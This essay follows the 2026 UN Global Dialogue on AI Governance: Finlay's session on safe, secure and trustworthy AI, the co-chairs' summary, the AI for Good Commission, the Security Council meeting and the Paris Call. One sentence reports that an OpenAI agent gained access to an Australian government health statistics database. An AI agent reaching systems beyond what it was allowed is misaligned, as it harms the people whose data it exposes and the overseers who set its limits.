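*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, concludes that the idea of a rights-based approach to AI also divides countries. It finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all grounded their approach in international human rights law.

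The Group of 77's silence is weaker evidence of opposition than it may seem. Uruguay, a member, wanted the wording that the group's joint statement left out, and a statement from more than 130 countries can include only what all of them will accept. The scholars are more persuasive in arguing that access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access, is the one theme governments share that might produce real commitments. The consultation's result supports them.

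Civil society groups asked the chairs to include in the summary prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The proposed prohibition on biometric mass surveillance is close to the ban that Access Now could not get from Partnership on AI. The groups also wanted member states to ensure that civil society could take part meaningfully in capacity-building, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, rates the Dialogue only "partly open" because civil society faces medium barriers to meaningful participation.

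### Finlay's session

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted almost three hours and focused mainly on interoperability, meaning that countries' rules can work together without being identical. The United Nations transcript gives a good idea of what a forum of this size can and can't do.

Five speakers shared the 25-minute first panel. It was moderated by Virginia Dignum, who published her criticism of the UN Panel's independence the next day. Bilge Demirköz, a physicist on the UN Panel, was explaining its findings when Dignum told her she had five seconds left. Demirköz finished her answer in the minute set aside for closing remarks. Representatives of governments and other organisations then took turns at the lectern, where the microphone switched off automatically when a speaker's time ran out. At the end, participants wrote their priorities on sticky notes and handed them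 in at the door.

This is a poor way to settle a scientific disagreement, but some speakers brought useful evidence. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said that using AI to translate one set of AI rules into another proved much harder than his colleagues expected. He said that "transparency" under an international standard means a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means the company can provide evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore satisfy one rule and break another that uses the same word.

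Japan's experience was more encouraging. Its adviser, Yoichi Iida, said officials were comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with the one used by South-East Asian countries and had found many more similarities than gaps. He and Ahmed may both be right. Governments can agree fairly easily that AI should be transparent, but the engineers who have to comply then discover that each government meant something different by it.

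Bogantes Zamora made the most practical proposal, which she called minimum viable interoperability. Before the 2027 meeting she wanted governments to advance five things:

- common terminology
- comparable categories of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that countries can exchange
- methods for testing AI in many languages

Observers will be able to check in May whether any of what was proposed exists.

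Finlay closed with five takeaways: safety frameworks too often lack evidence; countries need a minimum baseline that builds on existing agreements; interoperability is necessary but does not guarantee safety; inclusion and openness should be central; and trust depends on independent testing and disclosure. These closely resemble the three requests she made in her opening remarks, before the panel and delegations spoke, so on their own they are weak evidence that the participants agreed with her.

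Some governments independently supported her position. Latvia, whose language has about two million speakers, asked for shared evaluation methods and open benchmarks that reflect linguistic diversity. Ethiopia came closest to the commitment in her July essay, saying that continuous and inclusive dialogue at the UN was essential for building "scientific consensus". Australia also wanted to build on existing work rather than start again. These were statements by individual delegations, and nobody asked the others whether they agreed.

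Finlay also mentioned visas as a practical obstacle to inclusion. The next session is in New York, so many participants will need US visas to attend.

### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
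2. Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
3. People must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Governing AI is too big a job for any one government, company or institution, so they need to cooperate more, and the UN is well placed to convene them because its membership is universal.

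The four areas do not include scientific consensus-building. The fourth loosely matches Finlay's first proposal, to connect separate scientific efforts, but it calls for more coherence among existing initiatives in general. Her second proposal was to strengthen the institutions that test AI, and none of the four areas mentions testing. The second area supports knowledge-sharing and access to technology, which would help open science but falls well short of her third proposal.

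The four areas roughly follow the Dialogue's four thematic sessions. The last area corresponds to Finlay's session and keeps the aim of interoperable approaches, but includes nothing specific about safety. Capacity, which governments had ranked first in the consultation, appears in both of the first two areas.

The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That leaves few parts of AI governance on which governments could be said to agree. The legal scholars' findings also bear on the third area of agreement, which groups child protection with human rights. Every government can easily support protecting children, so the grouping makes the convergence on rights look firmer than the statements suggest.

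On a strict reading, the Geneva meeting failed Finlay's test, but it did better on a looser one. The Brookings participants saw different international forums converging on the same AI risks, and partly credited the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. This convergence is roughly what Finlay expects shared science to produce, and it required no formal commitment. But Bengio helped lead both reports, so the forums may be converging partly on the views of one group of researchers.

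Assessments of the meeting were mixed. Several Brookings participants were optimistic, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear, because the UN was about to change its leadership and great-power rivalry limited what it could do. One speaker thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions. Finlay's proposal to connect separate efforts fits that role well.

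In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (January 2026), New York University researchers Camelli and de Mooij urged the UN to make the process both inclusive and "action-orientated". After the summary came out, Joris de Mooij argued in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that inclusivity gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Finlay's essay does not address this trade-off, in which involving more governments in making a rule also allows more of them to weaken it.

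### The UN's own table for executives

On 2 July, the day after Finlay's essay appeared, a UN agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which looks rather like the lunch she had criticised. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and government, technology executives and the heads of UN agencies. Its founders were President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who runs the International Telecommunication Union.

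Benioff had sat next to Macron at Évian two weeks before. Other members of the Commission include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which was also invited to the Évian lunch. The Commission follows the model of an earlier UN commission on broadband, and held its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended.

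The political members are quite different from the G7 and include the leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria, Togo, Kazakhstan, Estonia and Singapore. The Commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. They had little to gain from a discussion of who may use Anthropic's latest model.

The Commission therefore addresses part of Finlay's complaint, since its executives meet leaders from countries that rarely get their attention. It does less for people who are neither executives nor officials. Tanner and colleagues do not mention trade unions, consumer groups or human rights organisations when they describe its membership. The Commission also undermines her essay's contrast between private meetings of the powerful and the UN's open, scientific work, because the UN now does both. Benioff, who was only a guest at Évian, helped to launch the Commission.

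### What Finlay wanted by September

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora published their Fortune article on 21 September, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. They called the Geneva meeting "an important first step" and wrote that it had given the world a roadmap. Yet their first complaint was that scientists and diplomats still had no structured way to talk to each other, which amounts to an admission that the meeting had not achieved what Finlay had hoped for in July.

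Her proposals had also changed a good deal:

| | July essay | September article |
|---|---|---|
| Science and policy | Connect the safety reports, the UN Panel and the testing institutes | Create a formal channel from the UN Panel into the Dialogue's negotiations before May 2027 |
| Testing | Strengthen the institutions that evaluate AI | Release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds |
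| Rules | None proposed | A common safety baseline, grounded in human rights law |
| Participation | No practical measure | A trust fund, and joint trials by regulators in different countries |
| Openness | Build infrastructure for open science | Developers publish safety protocols, with monitoring and reporting of incidents |

The demand for testing is the biggest change. In July, Finlay wanted better measurements and left governments to decide what to do with them. Now she and Bogantes Zamora wanted a rule that could stop a company from releasing a product. Such a rule would strengthen her crash-test comparison, but they did not explain who would set the thresholds, who would run the tests or what would happen to a company that released a system anyway. They also wrote of "new AI systems" in general. A government would surely want to exempt a spelling checker, so the rule needs to define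 which systems are dangerous enough to test.

They exaggerated the separation between science and diplomacy. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation points out, and it did so in Geneva. But a presentation to thousands of people is a poor substitute for a conversation. Through a formal channel, diplomats could send the Panel questions while still working on a text and receive written answers that explain how strong the evidence is. The Panel could answer without recommending anything.

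The common baseline has a problem that Finlay herself had raised in Geneva, where she said that frameworks should be made by the world's majority and "not only by a few powerful nations". The four frameworks that she and Bogantes Zamora name first are the OECD's principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit, and UNESCO's recommendation. The first two come from initiatives that 118 countries never joined, and the third comes from the industry. Only UNESCO's has nearly worldwide backing. Reusing existing texts saves years of work, but most countries had no part in writing them.

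The trust fund would do more for participation than any of the July proposals, although the article gives no amount and names no donor. The joint trials would use regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before a full launch. The article bases this idea on a network through which financial regulators in different countries already test new products together. A small group of countries would go first and publish what they learned. This is sensible, and it means accepting that a few countries sometimes have to start without everyone else.

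Finlay and Bogantes Zamora were too optimistic in calling their suggestions "no regret" actions with no downside. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates had warned at their own session that a single standard could end up at the lowest common denominator. Companies could then cite a weak UN baseline as proof that their products were safe.

### From September to December

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments were paying attention to AI, but mentioning it did not commit them to anything.

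On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which had hosted the Évian lunch, called the meeting. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei all spoke to the Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Panel members can make such policy recommendations only outside the Panel, and governments may struggle to tell whether its co-chair is speaking for the Panel when he addresses the Security Council.

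The executives had moved closer to Finlay's position on outside checks since the lunch in June. Amodei now proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, and again asked for common standards. Both men were still describing what they wanted governments to set up, though either could invite outside testers in without waiting for governments to act.

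Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. That autumn the two countries, the most powerful in AI, reached a narrow deal on AI incidents without the other 191 UN members. In July the Brookings participants had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between the two, so the deal was a small improvement on what they expected.

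Another attempt followed in Paris on 9 November, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

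The Paris Call addresses some of the same issues as the Fortune article, but the words "where appropriate" make its promise on testing much weaker, because it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. The six-country group produced another voluntary text, so it gave up the UN's breadth without getting the more definite agreement that a smaller group was supposed to make possible.

On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Finlay's test will be fairer in New York than it was in Geneva, because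 governments will have to reach an agreement for the first time.

Secretary-General Guterres wanted to go further, and on 23 November he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline would fall about two months after the Compact review, and the United States opposes global governance of any kind. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
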